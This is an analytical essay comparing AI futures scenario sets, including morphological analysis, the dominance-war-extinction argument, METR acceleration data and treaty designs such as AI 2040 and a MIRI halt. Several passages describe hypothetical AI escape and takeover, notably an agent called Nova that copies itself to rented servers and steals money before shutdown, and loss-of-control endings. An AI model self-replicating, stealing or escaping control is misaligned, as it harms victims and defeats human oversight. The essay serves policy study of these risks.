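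It also gave two slightly different accounts of how it arrived at ten, one with no fixed target but an expectation of about ten, and the other with a target of at most ten. Either way, concern for readers probably shaped the grouping at least as much as the combinations did.

Several of the ten stories shared their early years, so the team wrote common openings and split them at a distinctive event. The result was five scenarios with two endings each:

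- **Plateau:** Training data runs short and AI progress slows. AI becomes an ordinary tool in A Bright Winter, while criminals exploit open models in Decentralised Mayhem.
- **Big AI:** A few American companies dominate. Their agents do an estimated 40 percent of America's cognitive work in The Agent Economy. In Silicon Blackmail the companies force the EU to weaken its data rules by threatening to withdraw.
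- **Diplomacy:** An AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before its makers shut it down, which frightens governments into talks. Licensed Utopia ends with a treaty, and Unstable Pause with a breakdown of trust.
- **Arms Race:** American and Chinese state-backed projects compete, leading either to war in Hot War or to a lasting standoff in Multipolar World.
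- **Take-off:** AI research becomes fully automated and superintelligence follows. The endings are The Cognitive Revolution and Loss of Control.

On its main web page, the Centre for Future Generations sorts its five scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. It tells readers that the underlying framework contains more factors. The team chose morphological analysis to get beyond the two-axis grid but still presented its results on one, and neither axis shows whether there is a treaty or whether AI is aligned.

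### What a yes-or-no treaty hides

Every yes-or-no variable needs a threshold, and all cases on the same side of it count as the same. A developer 13 months ahead of its competitors counts as a clear front-runner, just like one five years ahead, but a developer 11 months ahead does not.

The treaty variable groups together the widest range of outcomes. A "yes" requires a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, that restricts the development of models above some threshold, either everywhere or outside designated international companies. "No" covers everything else, including no cooperation at all, voluntary standards that most companies follow, a binding deal between Washington and Beijing, and a treaty that every major country except China has signed. Real agreements are often partial in one of these ways.

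The writers brought such a deal back when they turned the combinations into stories. In the Diplomacy scenario by Özcan and colleagues, the American and Chinese leaders make the deal in early 2029 over a hotline set up after the Nova incident. Both countries will keep developing AI internally, but they will stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public, improve data centre security and ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. This does not count as an agreement under the Centre's definition, because it has only two parties and leaves development unrestricted.

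In this set of scenarios, a partial deal is a stage on the way to success or failure, never the final outcome. In Licensed Utopia, the two governments relax the restrictions once safety research improves, and in 2031 the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a licensing treaty. In Unstable Pause, trust erodes and competition drives a new round of larger models.

A third value for the treaty variable would have made this gap visible. With "none", "partial" and "comprehensive", the starting total would rise from 512 to 768, and the four rules would leave at most 330 combinations instead of 210. Giving all nine variables three values would raise the starting total to 19,683 (3⁹). It is therefore manageable to add a third value where intermediate outcomes matter most, as long as the team doesn't add one to every variable.

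### How reviewers and events changed the set

The Centre for Future Generations expected its rules to miss things, so it asked 20 outside experts to look for them. It invited people from universities, civil society and government and excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation. The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and discussed it in November. Comments continued to arrive until April 2025.

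The team's most important change was to add a lasting standoff to the Arms Race in response to feedback. Examining the 512 combinations more carefully would not have produced this ending, because none of the nine variables specifies whether rivalry leads to war, so Hot War and Multipolar World can have the same values on all nine.

The team restored another omitted outcome in response to the news. While they were writing, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released competitive open-weight models, which suggested that the American lead might narrow and that automated AI research might take place in many countries. The team then changed one of the Take-off endings so that its developers were more widely distributed. If they had finished the scenarios a few months earlier, they would have kept the more concentrated version.

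The value of outside review depends on who the reviewers are. The experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who were writing *AI 2027* during the same months. They knew the subject well, but they were unlikely to challenge assumptions that the two projects shared. The Centre conceded that its group might still underrepresent some perspectives, and that several people it wanted to include could not take part fully.

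### Six uncertainties in the British scenarios

GO-Science used morphological analysis on a smaller scale for its first AI scenarios in 2023. It drew on more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties with two extremes each, which made 32 combinations. It then checked each extreme against the others and discarded 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent. Experts voted on the remaining 13 and kept the five they considered most diverse and informative.

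GO-Science's consistency check left 41 percent of the combinations, almost exactly the share that survived the Centre's four rules. Its experts then rejected eight coherent futures, few enough for someone to read the list and object, while the Centre had to condense about 200.

The June 2026 update added labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty. GO-Science scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 (5⁶) combinations. It said it had used the same methodology, but gave no new count or shortlist of combinations. It rewrote all the stories, kept many of the old themes and added Augmented Growth to balance the risks with more opportunities.

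| Story | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what GO-Science thought plausible by 2030. A scenario that scores 1 for capability still has AI that writes nearly all code, and one that scores 5 for security still allows for some malicious use. Augmented Growth gets the top score for cooperation, although the Centre would have coded it as a world without an agreement. In that scenario, strategic rivalry continues, allies share safety standards for the most capable systems, other countries comply only in part, and compliance is hard to verify.

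Finer scales don't help with combinations that no story uses, and the table shows several. Whenever capability is 3 or higher, adoption is at least 4. GO-Science acknowledged that legal, regulatory and cultural obstacles could keep adoption low even if AI became very capable, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs, but it did not write that story. Capability reaches 5 only in Take-Off, where security and cooperation are both 1, so no story combines rapid progress with well-controlled AI. Open Frontier is the only story with a distribution score above 3, and in it attackers generally outpace defenders. The British set, like the Brussels one, therefore has no story in which powerful open models are widely available and reasonably safe.

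Users can narrow a set of scenarios further. When Britain's health department adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it treated advanced AI as a given and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This choice suited its question of how the health service could deploy AI and benefit from it, but it also removed both scenarios in which progress slows.

### Three questions and eight worlds

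A team can avoid discarding combinations by starting with very few variables. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) did this for American strategy in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who previously built AI systems for the US government. *Foreign Affairs* published the article in January, and Kritik Bakış (2026) reprinted the full text online.

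One set of scenarios starts from three questions. The first is whether AI will progress to superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning that it hits limits and remains much better at some things than others. The second is whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and the third is whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on using and spreading existing technology. Two answers to each question make eight worlds, and the set includes all of them.

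| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | An arms race, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States alone at the frontier |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Rapid proliferation |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead |
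| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long innovation race |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread AI systems abroad |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Competition like that over 5G networks |

Worlds 5 and 7 are a good argument against the Centre's rule on rivalry. In both, China races even though there is no superintelligence, but the two worlds call for different policies. Sullivan and Feldman think export controls would remain valuable for slowing China down in World 5. In World 7, China could copy American advances despite the controls, so they would help less and might in extreme cases hurt the effort to spread American systems. An official who had ruled out serious rivalry without automated research would miss this difference. World 8, where open-source models would probably dominate, comes closest to the undramatic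 open future that the two European sets lack.

Sullivan and Feldman admit that each of their questions has answers between the two extremes. China might invest moderately in frontier research, or catching up might be only somewhat hard. They suggest that policymakers keep the two extremes and shift the odds between them, so that a partial Chinese effort, for example, would raise the chance that China follows closely or unexpectedly closes the gap.

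This works if the middle position is temporary and China eventually catches up or falls behind. It works less well if China stays in the middle, a year behind for a decade, selling cheap, adequate models to half the world. The customers, alliances and dangers would then differ from those in either extreme, so a suitable policy might not be a compromise between the policies for the two extremes.

The answers also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that whether Beijing races will depend partly on how fast AI is improving and how hard it is to catch up. They think that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would probably start racing "overnight", turning World 2 into World 1. Some of the eight worlds may therefore be stages on the way to others.

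The matrix has no axis for a treaty or for alignment. Agreements between Washington and Beijing appear only as options the two governments might try within a given world. Sullivan and Feldman would wait until superintelligence looked within reach before adding a question about whether it is beneficial or dangerous. Adding both axes now would make 32 worlds, as many as GO-Science had in 2023 before it started discarding combinations.

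## Setting how superintelligence arrives

Superintelligence arrives in four of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds, and AI runs into limits in the other four. Many teams decide whether it will arrive before they write any scenarios, and that decision often determines how many endings they find. If AI research speeds up so much that the leader leaves everyone else behind, elections, alliances and trade lose most of their influence, and only a few endings remain. Otherwise, these still matter, and the possible endings are much harder to list.

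*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) is a clear example because it argues for its endings instead of telling a story. It assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development and concludes that a race between superpowers would probably end in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world, the superpowers fight a major war, or humanity loses control of its AI systems.

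### From one race to three endings

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No agreement stops the superpowers from developing dangerous AI.
2. AI systems take over the parts of AI research that hold back progress. From then on, a country's strength in every strategically important field depends on how good its best AI is at AI research.
3. The best AI also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage keeps growing.
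4. The leader turns this advantage into military power and eventually gains a decisive strategic advantage.
5. The superpowers see this coming, so they race to superintelligence.
6. If a lagging superpower realises that it is about to lose for good, it will probably attack the leader's AI programme while it still can. This starts a major war.
7. If nobody stops the leader, it either keeps control of its AI and dominates the world permanently, or loses control of it. In the second case humanity dies out or permanently loses power.

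The second step does the most to keep the number of endings small. According to the paper, a future with fast AI progress should be easier to predict than most futures, because access to AI decides nearly everything in it. Even middle powers can do little except side with a superpower and hope that it wins. But being easy to predict once it has begun does not necessarily make such a future likely.

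The three endings also depend on different parts of the argument, so an objection that defeats one may leave the others standing.

| Ending | What it needs | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| One superpower dominates | A lead big enough to disarm every rival, AI that stays under the leader's control, and no successful attack on the leader | A rival that is close behind |
| Major war | A laggard that believes it is about to lose for good and thinks an attack could work | A real decisive advantage |
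| Loss of control | AI that can escape human control, built before anyone knows how to align it | A single leader, or any lead at all |

The war ending depends on what governments believe, and a mistaken belief in the fourth step would be enough to start the war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns of much the same three dangers but reports more doubts about that step. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such systems, and others expect espionage to erase any lead. The paper adds that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

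That war could begin in more than one way. In the three-ending argument, the laggard attacks because it can see that it is losing, either because AI progress is predictable or because the leader has failed to hide its programme. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that two sides might go to war because each thought it had a good chance of winning. Better information about a rival's AI would make this second kind of war less likely but could make the first more likely. An official deciding how open a national AI project should be needs to see both, but a set of scenarios with a single "major war" ending merges them.

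Loss of control depends least on how the race unfolds. Two evenly matched countries could each lose control of their AI, as happens in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Extinction would therefore still be possible even if the third and fourth steps were wrong.

If AI progress levels off before the second step, the authors say they cannot make detailed forecasts, because no single factor would then decide the outcome. They instead list three risks. Weaker AI might still produce disruptive new weapons, automation might concentrate power as unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, and persuasive AI might manipulate people on a huge scale. They think democracies and middle powers would be especially exposed.

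The paper develops none of these risks into an ending, although the first could easily become one. It says the new weapons might break mutual assured destruction, the principle that neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return. A country with such weapons might gain a decisive advantage without any takeoff. A plateau could therefore also end in dominance or war, along with many milder outcomes, yet the paper describes this part of the future in the least detail.

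### Three doctrines and a missing fourth

Other small sets of scenarios come from grouping similar beliefs. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts' public statements into three groups. In the *dominance doctrine*, the first actor to build superintelligence can easily neutralise everyone else's defences. In the *extinction doctrine*, humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out or is permanently subjugated. In the *replacement doctrine*, AI does much of the work people do now, but separate states and a recognisable economy survive.

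The table reduces the doctrines to three questions.

| Doctrine | Superintelligence soon? | Does the leader gain overwhelming power? | Do humans keep control? | Endings it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Yes | Yes | Yes | American or Chinese hegemony |
| Extinction | Yes | Makes little difference | No | Extinction or permanent subjugation |
| Replacement | Usually no | No | Yes | New jobs, mass unemployment, weakened democracy |

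The first two doctrines agree that superintelligence may come soon and that automated research will speed it up, but they disagree about whether anyone will learn to control it in time. A team that holds both shared beliefs and is unsure about control will arrive at two endings, dominance and extinction. If the team also considers what a desperate rival might do, it will also arrive at the third, war. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) starts from similar assumptions and describes the central choice for the United States as between a US-led project and a multilateral regime that includes China.

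People who hold the replacement doctrine argue about futures that are missing from a set of scenarios whose only endings are dominance, war and extinction. Some expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys, while others expect almost nobody to have a job. Some worry that governments will stop investing in their citizens' education and freedom if they no longer need those citizens' labour.

No row of the table has the answers yes, no and yes, which would describe a world where several countries have superintelligent AI, all of them control it, and none can overpower the rest. Amadori and colleagues were classifying opinions, so they did not need to include every combination, and perhaps few of the experts they read hold this view. But a scenario team that uses the doctrines as its list of possible futures will miss this one.

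The doctrines also work better for classifying statements than for classifying people. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge, and they place Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under all three doctrines, citing one of his essays for dominance, his estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe for extinction, and another essay as an example of replacement.

Governments may disagree about AI in the same way. Amadori and colleagues warn that a country that believes in dominance might take extreme measures to stop its rivals, while one that believes in replacement would find those measures unnecessary and provocative. Scenario writers who adopt one premise about takeoff tend to give it to all their characters, so they cannot show a war that starts because two governments disagree about what AI can do.

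Even the dominance ending leaves open who would rule. Amadori and colleagues note that whoever controls a superintelligence could overthrow their own government, and that an engineer might secretly build into the system a way to take control. "The United States wins" could therefore mean rule by an elected government, a company or a handful of staff.

### What a three-month lead is worth

An earlier version of the same paper, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Whether he is right depends partly on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader's AI is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower's.

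| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a 3-month lag | With a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 3.5 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

The two middle rows use real measurements. The evaluation group METR times human experts on a range of tasks, gives AI agents the same tasks, and tracks the length of the tasks the agents can complete reliably, measured by how long the experts take. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), that length doubled about every seven months over several years, and has more recently doubled every three to four months.

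The formula also helps clarify the third step of the argument. If the doubling time is constant, a fixed lag gives a fixed ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's. A follower three months behind stays behind by a factor of 1.8 if capability doubles every 3.5 months. The ratio grows only if the lag lengthens or the doubling time shortens. If the lag stays at three months but the doubling time falls from a year to a month, the leader's advantage rises from 1.2 times to 8 times.

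*AI 2027* describes even faster progress. Agent-4 makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so DeepCent's two-month lag amounts to more than eight years of progress at the ordinary pace.

The ratio doesn't determine whether the leader can turn its advantage into control over other countries. It depends on what is being measured, and an AI that can complete tasks eight times as long does not give its owner eight times the military power. A rival may also need only a few surviving warheads to deter an attack. Weapons also take time to build. Suppose the leader's AI designs a missile defence that takes two years to construct. After three months, a rival that is three months behind will have an AI as good as the one that designed the defence, and 21 months to find a way around it before it is finished. The leader's AI will have improved in the meantime, but the leader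 still has to build whatever it designs next. A short lead is much more useful if the leader can act on it immediately, for example with a cyberattack.

### Whether everyone else stands still

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. In the scenario, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin thought people with such technology ought to be able to defend themselves against the biological weapons that kill nearly everyone in 2030.

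Buterin roughly estimated that better air in buildings might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, tests with immediate results might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread 18-fold, which Buterin considered enough to stop even measles. An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so a defence that achieves this works even if the attacker's AI is eight times better. However, a better AI might design a more contagious disease, and Buterin conceded that these measures would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones.

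Buterin made a similar argument about hacking and persuasion. Software developers could use AI to find bugs and fix them before releasing a program. A person facing a superhuman persuader could get help from a slightly weaker AI that is loyal to them. Buterin didn't expect any of these defences to be perfect, but he thought a high chance that an attack would at least partly fail might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position in the world.

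Buterin is right that *AI 2027* neglects defence, but adding it might not save the people in the race ending. The defence he describes depends on the world's second-strongest AI, and in that ending a joint successor has already replaced the American and Chinese systems. People would need help from a third, independent system, which would probably be further behind. Buterin largely accepts this, writing that defence is unrealistic when one actor is very far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants advanced AI to spread, and considers a single dominant system dangerous even if its makers mean well.

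Extinction and dominance therefore remain possible under this objection, but both depend on the size of the lead. Buterin also admits that many of the defences would be hard to deploy quickly, and that the case for them gets stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive.

### Whether measured ability becomes power

Richard Ngo also made a broader objection to *AI 2040*, that it accepted the idea of a sharp takeoff too uncritically. He argued that AI had improved faster than almost anyone predicted, but that its effects on the world, apart from AI companies' revenues, had been "underwhelming". He thought people shown AI's current test scores ten or twenty years ago would have expected it to have gained enormous political power by now, made far-reaching scientific breakthroughs, or at least eliminated many office jobs.

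Part of this is already out of date. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported that one of its models had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematical results, answering one open question after another. But Ngo's main point was the gap between test scores and power, and mathematical proofs do not give a country control over its rivals.

Ngo suggested several explanations for the gap. AI systems may rely on memorisation more than people do, and so do worse on unfamiliar tasks than their scores suggest. Bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy may also hold them back. Ngo favoured the explanation that many capable minds can still fail to make cumulative progress, which Ngo thinks has happened in psychology.

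Ngo expected the AI industry to gather power gradually, so that in 10 to 20 years controlling AI might matter about as much in geopolitics as controlling the American or Chinese military does today. That would be an enormous change, but it doesn't resemble dominance, war or extinction, so the three-ending set leaves it out.

Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with some of Ngo's criticisms but strongly rejected this one. He pointed to years of published predictions about AI's effects on society, starting with the 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. That scenario had overestimated AI-powered persuasion. But AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and AI had contributed more to economic growth than either scenario predicted. Kokotajlo also argued that using AI inside companies to speed up AI research is itself a real-world effect, probably the most important one, and that it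 was happening faster than almost everyone had expected.

This last point is a good answer on the second and third steps. A takeoff could begin inside a few companies while most offices carried on as before, so slow change elsewhere is weak evidence against a takeoff. The answer is less complete on the fourth step, because a country that wants to disarm its rivals has to build and test things in the physical world and get institutions to use them. Ngo's slow links would matter there.

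### The pace of progress in 2026

In November 2026, METR published evidence on the second and third steps from its investigation of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI's own contribution to research and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

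Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought the METR report strongly supported the conclusion that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately supported the conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power disproves the strictest views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow progress later. The second step of the argument above now looks much more likely, and the third somewhat more likely.

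METR's second analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), examined the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and *log-perplexity* measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. From 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has been falling by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

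OpenAI attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation. It also said that AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models, and that a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of delayed research at once, along with much more computing power. If gw is right, the steep part of the line largely reflects OpenAI catching up and should flatten once the backlog is gone, whereas a growing contribution from AI should keep the line steep or make it steeper.

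The sevenfold figure also exaggerates how much AI as a whole has sped up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz noted that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 even though pretraining had improved little, because OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training. Measuring pretraining alone therefore makes that period look slower than it was. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration is a better guide to overall progress, though it concerns a different company.

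Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a case closer to Ngo's, using other internal data on the length of real tasks that AI completes at OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI finished with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy.

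Naam's data challenge Kokotajlo's reply more directly than Ngo's examples did, because they concern work inside the companies where a takeoff would begin. But they don't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic, because AI could double the pace of research by doing a very large number of short tasks while people still handle the long ones. The data do raise doubts about how soon companies could do without those people, which matters because the three-ending argument requires AI to take over all the work that holds research back.

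### How far behind the followers are

Dominance also requires the leader to stay well ahead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of the best models that anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Barry's October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity, where the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

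In Raschka's earlier figures, the gap does not widen steadily. On its release day in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind. At their releases, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. No single American company has a clear lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, with Google close behind.

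The leader's advantage, measured as a ratio, can keep growing even if these lags stay the same. If progress doubles in speed, the doubling time halves and the ratio is squared. With a three-month lag, a change from doubling every seven months to doubling every 3.5 months raises the leader's advantage from about 1.3 times to 1.8 times, still far below the eightfold advantage that comes with monthly doubling. The cybersecurity lag may matter more to a defence ministry, because hacking is one of the few areas where a country could use a lead immediately.

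The figures cover only models that companies have released. Raschka notes that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer. Followers may also be keeping up partly through distillation, as Anthropic has complained. If a leading company stopped releasing its best models once they were doing most of its research, when the lag would matter most, its rivals could no longer distill them, and the lag could start to grow after holding at about three months for years.

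## Writing a treaty into a scenario

The argument that ends in dominance, war or extinction starts from the assumption that no agreement stops the superpowers from building dangerous AI. Teams that drop this assumption often have the powers sign a treaty and say little more about it. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, recorded its treaty as a 1 or a 0. A writer who puts a treaty into a scenario has at least seven choices to make, and changing any of them can change the ending.

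| Choice | Questions for the writer |
|---|---|
| Parties | Do two governments sign, or a coalition, or every country with large data centres? |
| Limits | Does the agreement restrict chips, training, research or particular uses of AI? |
| Verification | Does anyone inspect, or do the parties report on themselves? |
| Enforcement | Does a violator lose its reputation, money, trade or data centres? |
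| Duration | Does the agreement end on a date, when researchers solve a problem, or never? |
| Benefits | What do countries get for what they give up? |
| Collapse | What can each party do the day after the agreement fails? |

Three options for each of the seven choices would make 2,187 (3⁷) possible treaties. A writer doesn't need a story for each one, but a writer who has worked through the seven choices will know which of them the ending depends on.

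Verification is the choice that scenario writers most often take for granted. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by who checks compliance. The strictest agreements give an independent body the right to inspect. Under others, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40 percent, has no oversight. Agreements with independent inspection also come mostly from the 1990s, when states made 17 new ones. They made none in the 2000s. A scenario in which the powers sign a treaty and inspectors arrive the next month therefore depicts one of the less common kinds of agreement.

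Inspectors can check some treaty limits more easily than others. The United Nations (2025) considers computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because the most advanced AI needs a lot of it and governments can track the hardware or change its design. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) outlines workable ways to check AI agreements but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Two governments might therefore cap training in large data centres and leave military drones alone. A scenario with a yes-or-no variable for a treaty would have to count that partial agreement as either a success or no agreement.

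### The deal in AI 2040

*AI 2040* makes all seven choices. As *Introducing Plan A* describes the scenario, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They then trace the chips already sold, and the team estimates they could find 98.5 percent of them. All of these go into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. Scott Alexander thought the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

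In this scenario, the world stops all new training runs for about six months in 2029 while governments negotiate. Training then resumes under *total research transparency*, which the blogger hardlyworking1 describes in *Executive summary* as requiring the leading companies to publish their algorithms, though not their trained models. The two governments raise a ceiling on AI capability together, at the same rate, and everyone in the world can use the permitted models. The governments hold back algorithmic progress, so most of the improvement comes from more computing power.

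Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the new wealth. They can express their views but have little voting power. Alexander calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" because he thinks no other country could do much with AI anyway.

The team wants the deal to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, partly because agreements break down and partly because verification becomes less reliable over time. It assumes that a cheating government might hide the remaining 1.5 percent of chips, and calculates that a secret project using them would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. But as chips and algorithms improve, somebody could eventually train a dangerous system on hardware too small for inspectors to find, which would end any agreement between rivals who distrust each other.

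The scenario relies on *mutually assured compute destruction* to enforce the treaty. America builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in Canada, within America's. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, adds that each side's chips need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If one government breaks the deal, its rival can cut off the messages and destroy the data centres within its reach, but should expect to lose its own.

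### The MIRI team's halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants the world to stop much sooner. In its own set of four scenarios, it found a halt the only acceptable course. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by a team at the institute, includes a full draft agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and forbids research towards superintelligence. The halt would last until people can develop superintelligence safely, which the team thinks could take decades.

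A halt is simpler to inspect than a managed advance. Under a halt, governments have to declare their computing power and admit inspectors, but they don't have to show a rival their newest algorithms, because nobody is allowed to develop new ones. The MIRI team concedes that its agreement would give up some benefits of AI, surrender the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It also sees some risk of authoritarian abuse, though less than on the present course.

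The two designs differ most over research. *AI 2040* requires companies to publish their research, while the MIRI agreement suppresses the dangerous part. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that controls on giant data centres would not prevent extinction if researchers could still share ever more efficient algorithms. This reader wanted to confine advanced knowledge to vetted researchers, with Chinese officials in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant objected that if only the two governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. One of the scenario's authors added that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system is safe.

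The disagreement depends on whether superintelligence could run on modest hardware. If it needs enormous data centres, publishing the algorithms is fairly safe and stops any company from building a secret lead. If a few racks of chips are enough, chip accounting fails and published research helps anyone who wants to cheat. Nobody knows which is true, so anyone who includes one of these treaties in a set of scenarios ought to state which they assume.

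A coalition that halts AI development also has less to offer the countries it restricts. A talk on the MIRI proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares the proposal with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the nuclear states kept their weapons and other countries received access to nuclear power as a kind of compensation. Partners in *AI 2040* can be promised a share of rapid growth, but a coalition that has frozen AI can share only what existing systems produce.

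One of *AI 2040*'s authors wrote in the same discussion that a halt "might even be better than Plan A". The project is still concerned that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

### Assuming that governments will want it

Both designs require governments to want something they don't want now. The MIRI team says that nobody will implement its agreement tomorrow, and offers it as an end goal to be reached in stages. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) describes a United States publicly committed to winning. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. Three months later the Commerce Department withdrew the previous administration's rule on exports of advanced chips, two days before it was due to take effect.

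Alexander explains that America in *AI 2040* is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change that the policy depends on.

The objection is strong, but it doesn't apply equally to both countries. Friedman points out that private companies own America's labs and data centres, that Congress controls spending, that courts protect property, and that formal treaties need the Senate's consent. All of this is true, but the scenario is about what would happen if an American government wanted the deal, and isn't a test of these constraints. Its authors don't claim that such a government exists, and individually give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening.

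Friedman's points about China weaken the scenario more, because it claims to portray China realistically. The AI Futures Project expects the Chinese leadership to want a deal once it understands what is at stake. Friedman answers that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to better AI from a consortium that exposes their research, constrains their armed forces and reduces the Party's power. The terms also have to satisfy Washington. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but those are the concessions Washington is least likely to make.

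Inspections can't solve this. Suppose the United States would sign only if it kept a lead of at least six months, and China would sign only if that lead were at most three months. Better monitoring would not bring those demands closer together. Fear might, because a government that expects to lose control of AI altogether will accept terms it would otherwise refuse. But the scenario would then depend on how frightened both governments are, so it should include their fear as a variable.

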